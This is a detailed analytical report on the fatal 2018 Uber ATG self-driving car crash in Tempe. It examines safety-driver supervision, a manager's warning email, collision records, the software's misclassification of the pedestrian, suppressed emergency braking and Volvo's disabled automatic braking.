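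Fatigue explains little about the crash, however. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. She also spent much less time at the wheel than her shifts suggest. Even if she drove all of her 234 recorded hours after going solo in October, she averaged less than three hours a shift. Her phone was streaming a show before she left the garage, so her distraction seems to have come from a settled belief that the car could manage without her, not from a gradual loss of concentration on the road. Shorter shifts would have helped other operators but probably would not have changed her behaviour that night.

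### How ATG checked on its operators

ATG's rule against phones was clear enough. Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe banned phone use in the left seat, and the former Tempe operator called this one of the biggest rules. The NTSB criticised ATG for placing the phone policy inside a larger booklet and not having operators sign it separately. This was poor practice but probably made little difference, because the operator had signed an agreement to follow the booklet's rules and there is no suggestion that she was unaware of this one.

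Enforcement was the weaker part of the supervision. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but ATG said that it spot-checked the video infrequently, usually after a report that somebody had broken a rule. It kept records only of checks that found a violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training. ATG's disciplinary scheme put any physical use of a phone while operating a test car in its most serious category, alongside drug use and reckless driving that led to a crash or near miss, and the penalty was dismissal. The phone policy was looser. Under it, a violation could lead to discipline "up to and including termination", and operators could use a mounted device hands-free for work such as navigation. Some of the nine who kept their jobs may have committed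 a lesser offence under that wording. The details of their cases are missing, but ATG appears to have applied its strictest rule about half the time.

After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab that the company had a zero-tolerance policy and had fired roughly a dozen operators for using phones. This is more than the nine in the NTSB's report, perhaps because her figure included part of March 2018. She did not mention the operators whom Uber had retrained rather than fired.

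ATG was mostly looking at people whom somebody had already reported, so the 18 violations it found in 11 months are a minimum and a poor measure of how common phone use was. At the staffing of March 2018, Tempe's operators would have worked about 1,200 shifts a week. If operators had used a phone in one shift out of a hundred, Tempe alone would have had 12 cases a week and passed 18 within two weeks. Managers could still tell from the 18 violations that some operators were using their phones on the road despite the rule.

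Checking more often would not have taken much time. If supervisors had watched ten minutes of video from one shift in five, they would have seen each operator about once a week, and each of Tempe's 16 supervisors would have spent about two and a half hours a week on it. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so almost any ten minutes of video from that trip would have given a supervisor reason for concern. It is not known how often she had done this before. The NTSB found no evidence that ATG had ever looked at a video of her, and her supervisor did not recall reviewing one. She had a clean disciplinary record, and ATG had awarded her a bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative for the last quarter of 2017.

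The change to solo driving also weakened the system for reporting violations. ATG encouraged operators to report one another, and those reports prompted most of the video checks. Until the autumn of 2017, the event tagger in the next seat was the person best placed to see a phone in the driver's hand. Once the driver was alone, a colleague could witness a violation only from outside the car, and supervisors had fewer reasons to check the video. ATG would have had to increase its random checks to make up for this, but it could not document that it had done so.

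The tablet also made the remaining checks harder, because a solo operator had a legitimate reason to glance down at the middle of the dashboard. The operator in the crash kept her phone just below the tablet, out of the camera's view. Anyone who saw only a few seconds of the video could have believed her later claim that she had been using the tablet.

### Whether a second operator would have prevented the crash

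The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the one who remained and took away a layer of protection. It said a second person could have spotted and responded to a hazard, and would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. ATG's poor oversight made the loss of the second operator worse. The agency did not find that a second operator would have saved Herzberg, and its statement of probable cause does not mention the change in crew size. The answer depends on whether a tagger would have seen Herzberg in time and whether the driver would have been watching television with a colleague beside her.

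A tagger who saw Herzberg would have had very little time to help prevent the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of her by braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds. An attentive driver would have had to notice her and brake in that time, but with a tagger's warning, the tagger would first have had to notice her and shout, and the driver would then have had to look up, understand and brake. A later warning could still have led the driver to slow the car, which might have made the impact less severe or given Herzberg time to get clear.

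Rajkumar was more confident. He told CityLab that Herzberg's death might have been avoided if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier. He said this within days of the crash, without the data investigators later obtained, and his estimate looks optimistic. The operator looked up about one second before impact. Another half second would have given her about one and a half seconds, but the car needed two seconds of full braking to stop.

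The tagger might also have been looking at the laptop. There would have been little to write on this trip, since the ADS had been driving for 19 minutes without a takeover. But a tagger with nothing to write is bored too, and can become complacent for the same reasons as the driver. Two people watching the same reliable machine may each count on the other to notice a problem. If, as Uber claimed, the second person was only there to take notes, an early warning would have been even less likely. A tagger would have improved Herzberg's chances, but probably not by enough to rely on.

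The case that a tagger would have stopped the phone use is much stronger, because it does not depend on split-second timing. The show had been streaming for about 40 minutes when the crash happened, so a colleague in the next seat would have had time to notice the phone and object. The colleague could also have reported the operator for an offence punishable by dismissal, and most people would not put on a show in front of someone who could do that. The NTSB found that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road.

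A second person might not have kept the operator from watching the show, since colleagues cover for one another and a bored tagger might have watched it too. ATG's 18 phone cases date from a period that began in April 2017, when two-person crews were still the rule. If many of them happened with a tagger in the car, a second person was a weaker deterrent than it seems, but the NTSB does not give the date of each case or say how many people were in the car.

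Still, a driver who watches television for most of a trip is taking advantage of being alone. A second operator, even one who never looked up from the laptop, would more likely than not have prevented that and the crash. A camera that sounded an alarm when the driver looked away could have done much the same without a second salary. ATG had neither in its cars in March 2018, but it added the camera and went back to two operators per car after the crash.

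## The email of 13 March 2018 and the record of near misses and collisions

Robbie Miller, one of the employees who wanted the second operator back, emailed that request to ATG's leaders on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. He also wrote that the cars were routinely in damaging accidents, that operators and technology were both at fault, and that managers left serious incidents unreviewed for days or weeks. ATG's records, which the NTSB later summarised, contain far fewer collisions than Miller's figures imply.

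### Robbie Miller and the people he wrote to

Miller had worked on Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, and then at Otto, the self-driving truck company that Uber acquired. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, he worked at both for Anthony Levandowski, who later headed Uber's self-driving programme.

Accounts of Miller's job at Uber differ. The Information described him as a manager in the testing-operations group, MyJoyOnline as operations manager for the self-driving trucks, and Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, as the head of truck operations. These descriptions are compatible if the group tested trucks as well as cars, but they leave some doubt about how closely he worked with the cars. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018), Miller considered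 the truck project's safety procedures relatively good and those for the cars extremely inadequate, so he was at least partly criticising colleagues in another part of the division.

He sent the 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. Both men had the authority in those roles to act on its warning.

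Miller left Uber three days later, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*, and Gizmodo Australia reported that he was going to another job. Someone about to leave can speak more freely, but may also be settling scores. By December 2018 he was working for Levandowski again, at a self-driving truck start-up. Uber had fired Levandowski after he refused to testify in Waymo's lawsuit against the company.

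Miller's later public statements deserve more caution than the email, which he wrote to colleagues who could check what he told them. In August 2019, when he was chief safety officer at a Californian company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, he told Automotive News that other programmes were "spouting science fiction about things that are years away", according to The Truth About Cars. Streetsblog USA's *BRAKE TIME* (2019) also quoted him accusing the industry of dishonesty. He may well have been right, but his employer was selling a more modest technology and stood to gain from doubts about its rivals.

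### What Miller wrote about damage and discipline

Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* and road.cc both quote in full the short passage containing Miller's main claims. He began by telling the executives that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of "poor behavior of the operator or the AV [autonomous vehicle] technology". The Verge quoted only the part about the operator and reported that operators were usually to blame, but Miller's full sentence blamed both operators and the technology and did not say how often each was at fault.

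Miller then wrote that "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February", or about 13 or 14 times that month. He added that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". (Gizmodo Australia converted this distance to 24,140km inside the quotation marks.) An average American drives slightly less than 15,000 miles a year, so a driver with the same rate would hit something about once a year.

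Miller's two figures roughly agree. In late 2017 the fleet drove a million miles in 100 days, or 10,000 a day. At that pace, a hit every 15,000 miles means one every day and a half, or about 19 in February. That is more than the 13 or 14 cases of damage, but some hits may have left no damage, and the cars may have driven less in February than in the autumn. At 7,500 miles a day, they would have hit something exactly every other day. The agreement does not confirm either figure, because Miller may have worked out both from the same list of incidents.

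He also wrote that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal. ATG kept half of the operators it caught breaking its phone policy, which fits his description, but Ryan Kelley, the former Pittsburgh operator, lost his job over a single stop sign. His complaint, though, was about repeated poor driving. ATG's scheme required dismissal only at the highest of its three levels, so an operator could in principle have committed several lesser offences and kept the job. The NTSB does not say how often that happened.

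Miller was more cautious about recruitment, writing that several drivers "appear" not to have been properly vetted or trained. He may have judged this from their driving, without seeing their files.

### The incidents he described

In the most alarming incident, a test car in Pittsburgh swerved off the road and drove several metres along a sidewalk. None of the accounts mentions an injury. According to The Drive, Miller complained that the incident was "essentially ignored" for days, until he raised it with other managers.

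Miller, who had worked at Waymo, said he "would not have been surprised" if it had grounded its whole fleet "for weeks or longer" after the same behaviour. He cited no case in which Waymo had done so, but the contrast with Uber's several days of inaction is large even if he overestimated how strictly Waymo would have reacted.

In November 2017 an Uber car nearly caused a crash. Miller wrote a report on it and urged colleagues to investigate, but he said they ignored him and told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt. The Drive and The Verge both reported that a near collision took two weeks to investigate, and The Drive dated it to the end of 2017, so it was probably the November incident. If so, ATG did eventually investigate. The fleet would have driven about 140,000 miles in those two weeks at its usual pace, and if a software fault had caused the near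 collision, every car with the same software would have had that fault.

Miller also described a case in which a driver in the next lane prevented a crash with an Uber car only by swerving. Apparently neither the ADS nor the operator reacted in time. Such an event may not appear in the intervention figures, so ATG might learn of it only if somebody reviewed the car's data.

It is unclear whether the swerve was a separate event from the November near collision. MyJoyOnline reported that the email described three incidents, but gave details only of the sidewalk incident and the swerve. In The Drive's account of the late-2017 event, an Uber car nearly collided with another vehicle, which could also describe the swerve. Smart Cities Dive listed an actual collision among the incidents that ATG did not promptly investigate. This could be the third incident, or a careless description of the near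 collision. The email is therefore evidence of at least two serious incidents with a slow response, and perhaps three or four.

No account says how long the delay after the swerve lasted. More generally, Miller complained that senior managers did not review the logs of such incidents for days or even weeks. "This is not how we should be operating", he wrote. These complaints were easier to check than his accident rates, since anyone with access to the logs could see when a manager had first opened one.

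### His proposals and the reply

Miller asked for two people in every car, one to concentrate on the road and the other to monitor the software and log its mistakes. He also wanted ATG to stop testing after every accident and review all incidents immediately, including minor ones. He thought anyone on the project, from developers to safety drivers, should be able to ground the fleet over a safety problem, and that more staff should have access to the incident database. He called for "a culture rooted in safety", as quoted in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

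His most drastic proposal was to shrink the fleet. "I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development", he wrote, because the cars were already collecting "more than enough data". The figure was an operations manager's guess, and Thomason was better placed to know how much data the software engineers could use. But if Miller was even roughly right, most of the driving exposed the public to risk without helping the engineers.

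The smaller fleet would have made the other proposals practical. With 15 per cent of the cars and two operators in each, ATG would have needed only 30 per cent as many operators at any one time as it did with one per car. In Tempe, that would have meant six cars and 12 operators on the road instead of 40 cars and 40 operators. With the full fleet, stopping after every accident would have halted testing for much of February, when a car was damaged nearly every other day. With 85 per cent fewer cars, damage would have occurred about once a fortnight at the same rate per mile.

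None of the seven recipients answered Miller, according to sources who spoke to The Information. His own manager told him the team would look into the issues. The Drive wrote that executives reportedly ignored the email, which goes further than this evidence allows. Miller sent it on a Tuesday and left that Friday, and the crash happened on the Sunday. The recipients had three working days after the day it arrived, and busy executives can take that long over a serious message, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought of it. The two weeks ATG took over the near collision are better evidence of how quickly it usually dealt with such problems.

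The Information published the email in December 2018, a few days after news emerged that Uber had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In its statement, Uber neither confirmed nor disputed Miller's figures. It said that its "entire team is focused on safely and responsibly returning to the road", and that it would resume self-driving tests only after making safety improvements and getting Pennsylvania's permission. Corbett also reported Uber as saying that its internal safety review after the crash had covered the information in the email. Uber has not published what the review concluded about the accident rates.

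### A near miss every 100 miles

The Verge's article on the email also contains a figure for near misses, which reportedly occurred "as frequently as every 100 miles". This figure most likely comes from The Information's other reporting, as does the takeover rate of one every one to three miles, which appears in the same sentence. The Verge didn't credit either figure to the email, and the passages that other outlets quoted from the email don't contain the near-miss figure, so it isn't good evidence of what Miller told the executives.

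The wording suggests that 100 miles was the worst end of a range. If it had been the average, a fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would have had 100 near misses a day, or about 700 a week. That rate would be in line with Uber's earlier records, which show that the average distance between critical interventions varied between 50 and 196 miles in February and March 2017. If The Information's sources used "near miss" for the same kind of event, the cars had made no clear progress on this measure in a year.

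The near misses may not have been the same as critical interventions. A near miss ordinarily requires another car or a person to be close by, while a critical intervention could also be a takeover that only saved the car from costly damage. If the term had its ordinary meaning, one near miss every 100 miles would be considerably worse than the 2017 figures. The number has no definition, period or named source, so it is too weak to show a trend in either direction.

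The remark that near collisions happened "all of the time" supports the same conclusion, and Miller did report it to the executives. But the colleague who made it gave no number and may have been trying to get rid of him. The near misses that operators logged on the tablet would be better evidence than either, but the NTSB's final report gives no total for them.

### The 37 crashes and incidents in ATG's records

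The NTSB reported that ATG's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped test car.

The test car hit something in only two cases. In one, it hit a bent bicycle-lane post that leaned partly into its path. In the other, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car.

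The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2019) quotes Reuters, which described these events as at least two crashes in which Uber's cars "may not have identified roadway hazards". This is a reasonable reading of the bollard case. It is more doubtful for the parked car, because the operator was steering when the test car hit it, and the NTSB does not say whether the ADS had detected the oncoming vehicle. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* attributed all 37 events to the 40 cars based in Tempe. The NTSB refers to ATG's test cars generally and mentions five test locations in the same passage, so the Tempe cars probably accounted for fewer than 37.

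The ADS's driving may have contributed to some of the other 33 collisions. Drivers who run into the car ahead are usually legally at fault, but a car that brakes sharply for no visible reason makes such crashes more likely, and Uber's weekly figures included hard braking. The NTSB does not describe what the test cars were doing before each collision, so some of the 25 rear-end crashes may have followed a needless stop, and others may have happened while a test car was waiting at a light.

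By a rough calculation, Miller's figures differ widely from ATG's records. If Uber's cars kept driving 10,000 miles a day after reaching 2 million miles in December 2017, they had driven nearly 3 million miles by the time of the crash, almost all of them after September 2016.

| | Miller's email | ATG's records, as reported by the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2018 for the damage; none given for the hits | September 2016 to March 2018 |
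| Who was driving | Not stated | The ADS, at least until just before the event |
| Events per month | About 13 or 14 cars damaged | About 2 crashes and incidents |
| Miles per event of any kind | Not stated | About 80,000 |
| Miles for each time a test car hit something | 15,000 | About 1.5 million |

The claim about damage could be consistent with the NTSB's total. If 14 of the 37 events had happened in February 2018, 23 would remain for the other 17 months or so. That would be very uneven, since February accounted for perhaps a tenth of the miles, but one bad month is possible. The claim about hitting things is much harder to reconcile with ATG's records, which contain two such events in a year and a half. At one hit every 15,000 miles, the fleet would have hit that many things in three days.

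### How both records could be right

Miller most likely included accidents that happened while a person was driving. The NTSB asked about autonomous mode, but ATG's operators also drove by hand, for example when mapping a route, inside the garage or after a takeover. Miller named operators as a cause and complained about repeated infractions for "poor driving", which makes most sense if they were steering. The number of accidents is also plausible for manual driving. ATG had 254 operators in Tempe alone. If they had caused all 14 cases of damage in February, that would be one case per operator every 18 months, and including operators at other sites would lower the rate further.

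If this explanation covers most of the gap, the figure of 15,000 miles reflects how ATG's employees drove and parked more than how its software performed. It would still be a poor record for people whose job was to be the safety backup, but some news reports would have been wrong to cite it as the crash rate of Uber's cars in self-driving mode.

Manual driving cannot be the whole explanation, because Miller also blamed the technology. If the ADS regularly hit things, the NTSB's count should include those incidents. ATG may have left them off its list because they were too trivial, such as a tyre scraping a kerb or a mirror brushing a branch. That explanation is less convincing because the list includes minor rear-end collisions and two cases of vandalism.

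All 37 events on the list also involved another person or somebody else's property. A company has to keep track of those for insurers, the police and possible lawsuits, but it may record damage to only its own car elsewhere, perhaps in a maintenance log. Miller would have counted a bent wheel rim as a damaged car, while a lawyer compiling a list of crashes might not. There is no direct evidence that ATG divided its records this way, but it would explain how the ADS could have hit things without those collisions appearing in the NTSB's total.

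Some damage may also have happened on the closed courses that ATG used for training, where hitting an obstacle might damage a car without endangering anyone. Miller did not give locations or road types for his totals, so damage on closed courses could explain a few of the cases or none.

Another possibility is that ATG's records were incomplete. The NTSB got the figure of 37 from the company and does not describe checking it independently. If managers left incidents unreviewed for weeks, as Miller wrote, staff may also have misclassified some or failed to record them. IEEE Spectrum reported that Arizona's transport and public safety departments had collected no safety information from the companies, so there was no outside record in the state to compare with ATG's.

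ATG's records were incomplete, but nothing in the published evidence shows that it hid collisions from investigators. Noah Zych, ATG's head of system safety, belonged to the groups behind both the NTSB operations report and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The NTSB routinely includes company staff because it needs their technical knowledge, and a senior adviser from Volvo also belonged to the automation group. Uber's head of federal affairs wrote in a letter copied to members of a House subcommittee that the company had given the NTSB "complete access to information about our technology" (Burr, 2020). This broad assurance does not clearly cover dents that operators made in a garage.

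Miller could also have been wrong. He was writing a short, angry email as he left the company, and 15,000 is a round number, so it was probably an estimate. But he is unlikely to have made up figures that his readers could check, and The Information found 20 current and former employees who supported what he wrote, though they would have known more about the general pattern or particular incidents than the exact rate per mile. He could easily have been off by a factor of two, but it is hard to believe that he reported one hit every 15,000 miles when the true rate was one every 1.5 million.

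Differences in what the two records cover therefore explain the discrepancy better than a mistake on either side, but how much each difference contributes is unknown. ATG's incident entries for February 2018 could settle much of this question if they include who was driving, where the car was and what it hit. The NTSB published no monthly breakdown, and Uber has not released the entries. Meyhofer and Thomason could presumably have asked for the entries on the day Miller's email arrived.

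## What failed in the last six seconds, and what was known beforehand

The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The ADS tracked her but did not identify her as being in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then delayed braking for a second. Volvo's emergency braking was off, and the operator was looking down. Apart from the operator's conduct, none of these problems was specific to that night. Every Volvo XC90 in ATG's fleet ran the same software, so the company could have found the weaknesses without a crash.

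### How the ADS misjudged a person crossing the road

The ADS predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal, the direction in which objects of that kind usually travel. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. The ADS labelled objects it could not identify "other", gave them no goal, and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions and treated the object as new.

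The NTSB's automation report describes how the software classified Herzberg as she walked across the road from left to right. The first classification came from radar and the rest from lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distance with laser light. The speeds come from the NTSB's final report.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
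| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
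| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Until 2.6 seconds before the impact, the ADS kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Each time, it could no longer use her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. The position history it could use during that time always covered less than half a second.

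The assumption about goals caused the ADS to make wrong predictions even when the classification held steady. The NTSB recorded no change in classification between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have moved four or five feet to the right in that second, about a third of the width of a lane, but the ADS kept predicting a bicycle that would follow the lane to the car's left. The software would probably have needed to keep her earlier positions and also give them more weight than the goal.

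Classifying Herzberg correctly would have helped the ADS predict her path. The ADS assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but as long as it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could extrapolate from the person's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross the road. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because ATG had not designed the ADS to allow for jaywalkers.

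IEEE Spectrum reported that the ADS could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's fuller analysis, which found that the ADS could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. If the ADS had been unable to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, ATG would almost certainly have noticed in 50,000 laps of the Tempe loop, but it could much more easily have missed a fault that appeared only when the classification kept changing.

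At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the ADS planned to steer around her on the right. The plan treated her as stationary, but she was walking to the right, into the space the car would have used. By 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

### Why the car did not brake

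ATG limited the ADS's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the ADS classed the situation as an emergency and began action suppression. It withheld its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

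If the danger remained after one second, the ADS calculated whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake fully just to reduce the force of the impact. On Mill Avenue the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Because of a communication delay, it is unclear whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

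The limits also determined how early the ADS had to recognise a danger. The NTSB did not publish the following calculation, but the inputs are its own. At 44.6 mph, the car was travelling 19.9 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 7 m/s². In that time it would have travelled 25.6 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. Stopping from there at 7 m/s² would have taken another 16.2 metres, for a total of about 41.8. At 44.6 mph a car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the ADS had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact to stop in time. Without the limit on jerk, the stop would have taken 28.4 metres and could have started about 1.4 seconds before the impact. (The car's slowing for the turn changes these times by less than a tenth of a second.)

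At 2.1 seconds before impact, the ADS still classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay in the next lane. These errors in classification and prediction delayed its recognition of the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could not have stopped in time within either version of the limits, even without action suppression.

Braking would still have made the impact less severe. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If the ADS had started braking then, within both limits, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With a steady deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 18 mph. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g there, which would have been just enough to stop it if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Brakes take a moment to build up force,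 so a slow collision is more likely, but even slowing down might have given Herzberg time to step clear.

ATG told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly in 45 mph traffic can cause a crash behind it, and another vehicle had rear-ended a test car in 25 of the 37 incidents in ATG's records. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might make technical sense in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Once the ADS had established that the hazard was real and unavoidable, the risk of a false alarm was no longer a good reason not to brake.

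Many early accounts of the crash described a simpler design. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, relayed Uber's statement that the ADS could not make emergency braking manoeuvres, and said that the system was not designed to alert the operator. It also said that the ADS recognised the danger 1.3 seconds before impact and that the threshold for an emergency was a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². The final report replaced all four claims.

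### The reports about ride comfort

Some employees suspected another reason for the restrictions on braking. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with seven anonymous current and former ATG employees and on internal emails it had seen. It reported that in a November 2017 document, ATG's product team asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of 2018. At the rates of March 2017, a passenger on an 11-mile ride would have had between two and six bad experiences.

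Two days after that document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said such manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later, according to Business Insider, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard.

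The email is better evidence than the employees' recollections, though only Business Insider has reported seeing it. Its wording closely matches the term "action suppression", which the NTSB made public a year later, so it probably records the feature's introduction. If it does, ATG made its cars more dependent on the operator within weeks of cutting the crew from two to one. According to the NTSB, the ADS could still brake at 7 m/s² in March 2018, about three-quarters of the tyres' maximum, after the one-second delay and if that would prevent a crash, so the claim that the cars could no longer brake hard is overstated for that date.

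The evidence about the motive is weaker. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also give a smoother ride, and Matousek and Bort wrote in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the decision was made partly to impress Uber's new chief executive on a test ride. The timing is suggestive, but two days is a short time to design and agree on such a change in response to a memo, and the engineers may already have been working on it. The quoted passage doesn't mention comfort. ATG's stated worry about false alarms would have led to the same design. Employees described one likely source of these alarms, saying that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for solid objects and stopped the car. Uber denied this and said that its cars stopped for real branches.

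The limit on jerk looks more like a comfort setting, because passengers feel jerk as a lurch. But the NTSB gives no reason for the limit, and gradual braking also gives following drivers more time to react. The anonymous testimony shows at most that some people inside ATG believed comfort had influenced the braking rules.

### What the operator was doing

ATG's design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, and she was not watching the road. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that night, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She began the last one about six seconds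 before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about a second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The operator gave a different account, telling investigators that she had been monitoring the ADS's display and had used neither of her phones until she called 911, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The lack of any touch on the tablet does not disprove this, since she could have watched it without touching it. But the NTSB found that she was glancing at the bottom of the console, below the tablet, where she had put her phone before the drive, and this is stronger evidence against her account. Her streaming account was also playing a television show from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., which covers all her time on public roads that night. No recording shows her watching the show, but no other explanation in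 the evidence accounts for both the glances and the stream.

An attentive operator would have had a good view of Herzberg. Four nights later, police put an officer with a bicycle at the scene, in similar dark clothing and under the same lighting, and a test driver could see her from 637 feet. That driver was going 5 mph and knew where to look, so the distance is an upper limit, but it is nearly twice the Uber's distance from Herzberg when its radar detected her. The Uber's video makes the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, so viewers could wrongly conclude that nobody could have seen her sooner.

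The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. It measured the shorter time from the end of the curve, because drivers in a bend tend to watch their own lane. It also assumed that full braking had to begin about two seconds before the impact, which appears too strict. A full stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 2.1 seconds, but the car travels only 21 metres while braking, and at a steady 44 mph it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. The last moment for full braking was therefore closer to one second before the impact than two, not counting the time needed to press the pedal. The operator looked up too late even for that.

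Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that people supervising a self-driving car react worse than people who are driving, and that police ignored this evidence when they reconstructed the crash. It also accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by emphasising this effect in its analysis and then naming the operator's inattention as the cause. The first criticism has some merit, because the estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver, and an operator who had sat through 19 uneventful minutes might have been slower. The accusation of contradiction is less persuasive, because the NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and named ATG's failure to guard against it as a contributing factor. Research on complacency helps explain why an operator's attention drifts, but drift alone doesn't account for this operator's distraction, because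 her show was already playing when the car reached the public road.

*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the Business Insider investigation, argues that the primary fault lay with the operator and with ATG's arrangements for safety drivers, because all prototypes make dangerous mistakes. It ranks poor software second, because it gave a lapse by the operator more chances to be fatal. This describes the crash well, though ATG chose the software's limits as well as the arrangements for its safety drivers.

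### Volvo's automatic emergency braking

The Volvo came from the factory with two systems that could have helped. One warned the driver of an imminent collision, and the other, automatic emergency braking (AEB), applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving but switched off when the operator engaged the ADS. Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to set this up.

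Both companies gave the NTSB the same two reasons for not running Volvo's automatic emergency braking alongside ATG's automated driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (Streetsblog, 2019) reports that Uber officials also called the systems incompatible at the time because Volvo had designed the car for a human driver. The radar and braking conflicts were real obstacles, but the companies resolved both before ATG's cars returned to the road in December 2018.

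Volvo later simulated how its systems would have performed across 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In 17 of them, the car avoided her without any action by the driver, sometimes by slowing just enough for her to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly before the ADS identified the danger.

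The result depends on Volvo's assumptions that the car's sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The 20 simulated variations were not equally likely, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85 per cent chance that she would have survived. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked. Another reason for caution is that the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's published limit for responding to pedestrians and cyclists, when the AEB would have started to brake.

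The NTSB concluded that the Volvo's factory systems might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its force. Tests by other organisations support this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph.

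The collision warning might also have been enough. In Volvo's simulation it sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, about a second and a half before the operator looked up. She would have had roughly 1.4 seconds to raise her eyes and brake fully, which is tight but possible for someone with a foot over the pedal, as ATG's rules required. The ADS's own alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, when she was already looking at the road.

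### What ATG knew before the crash

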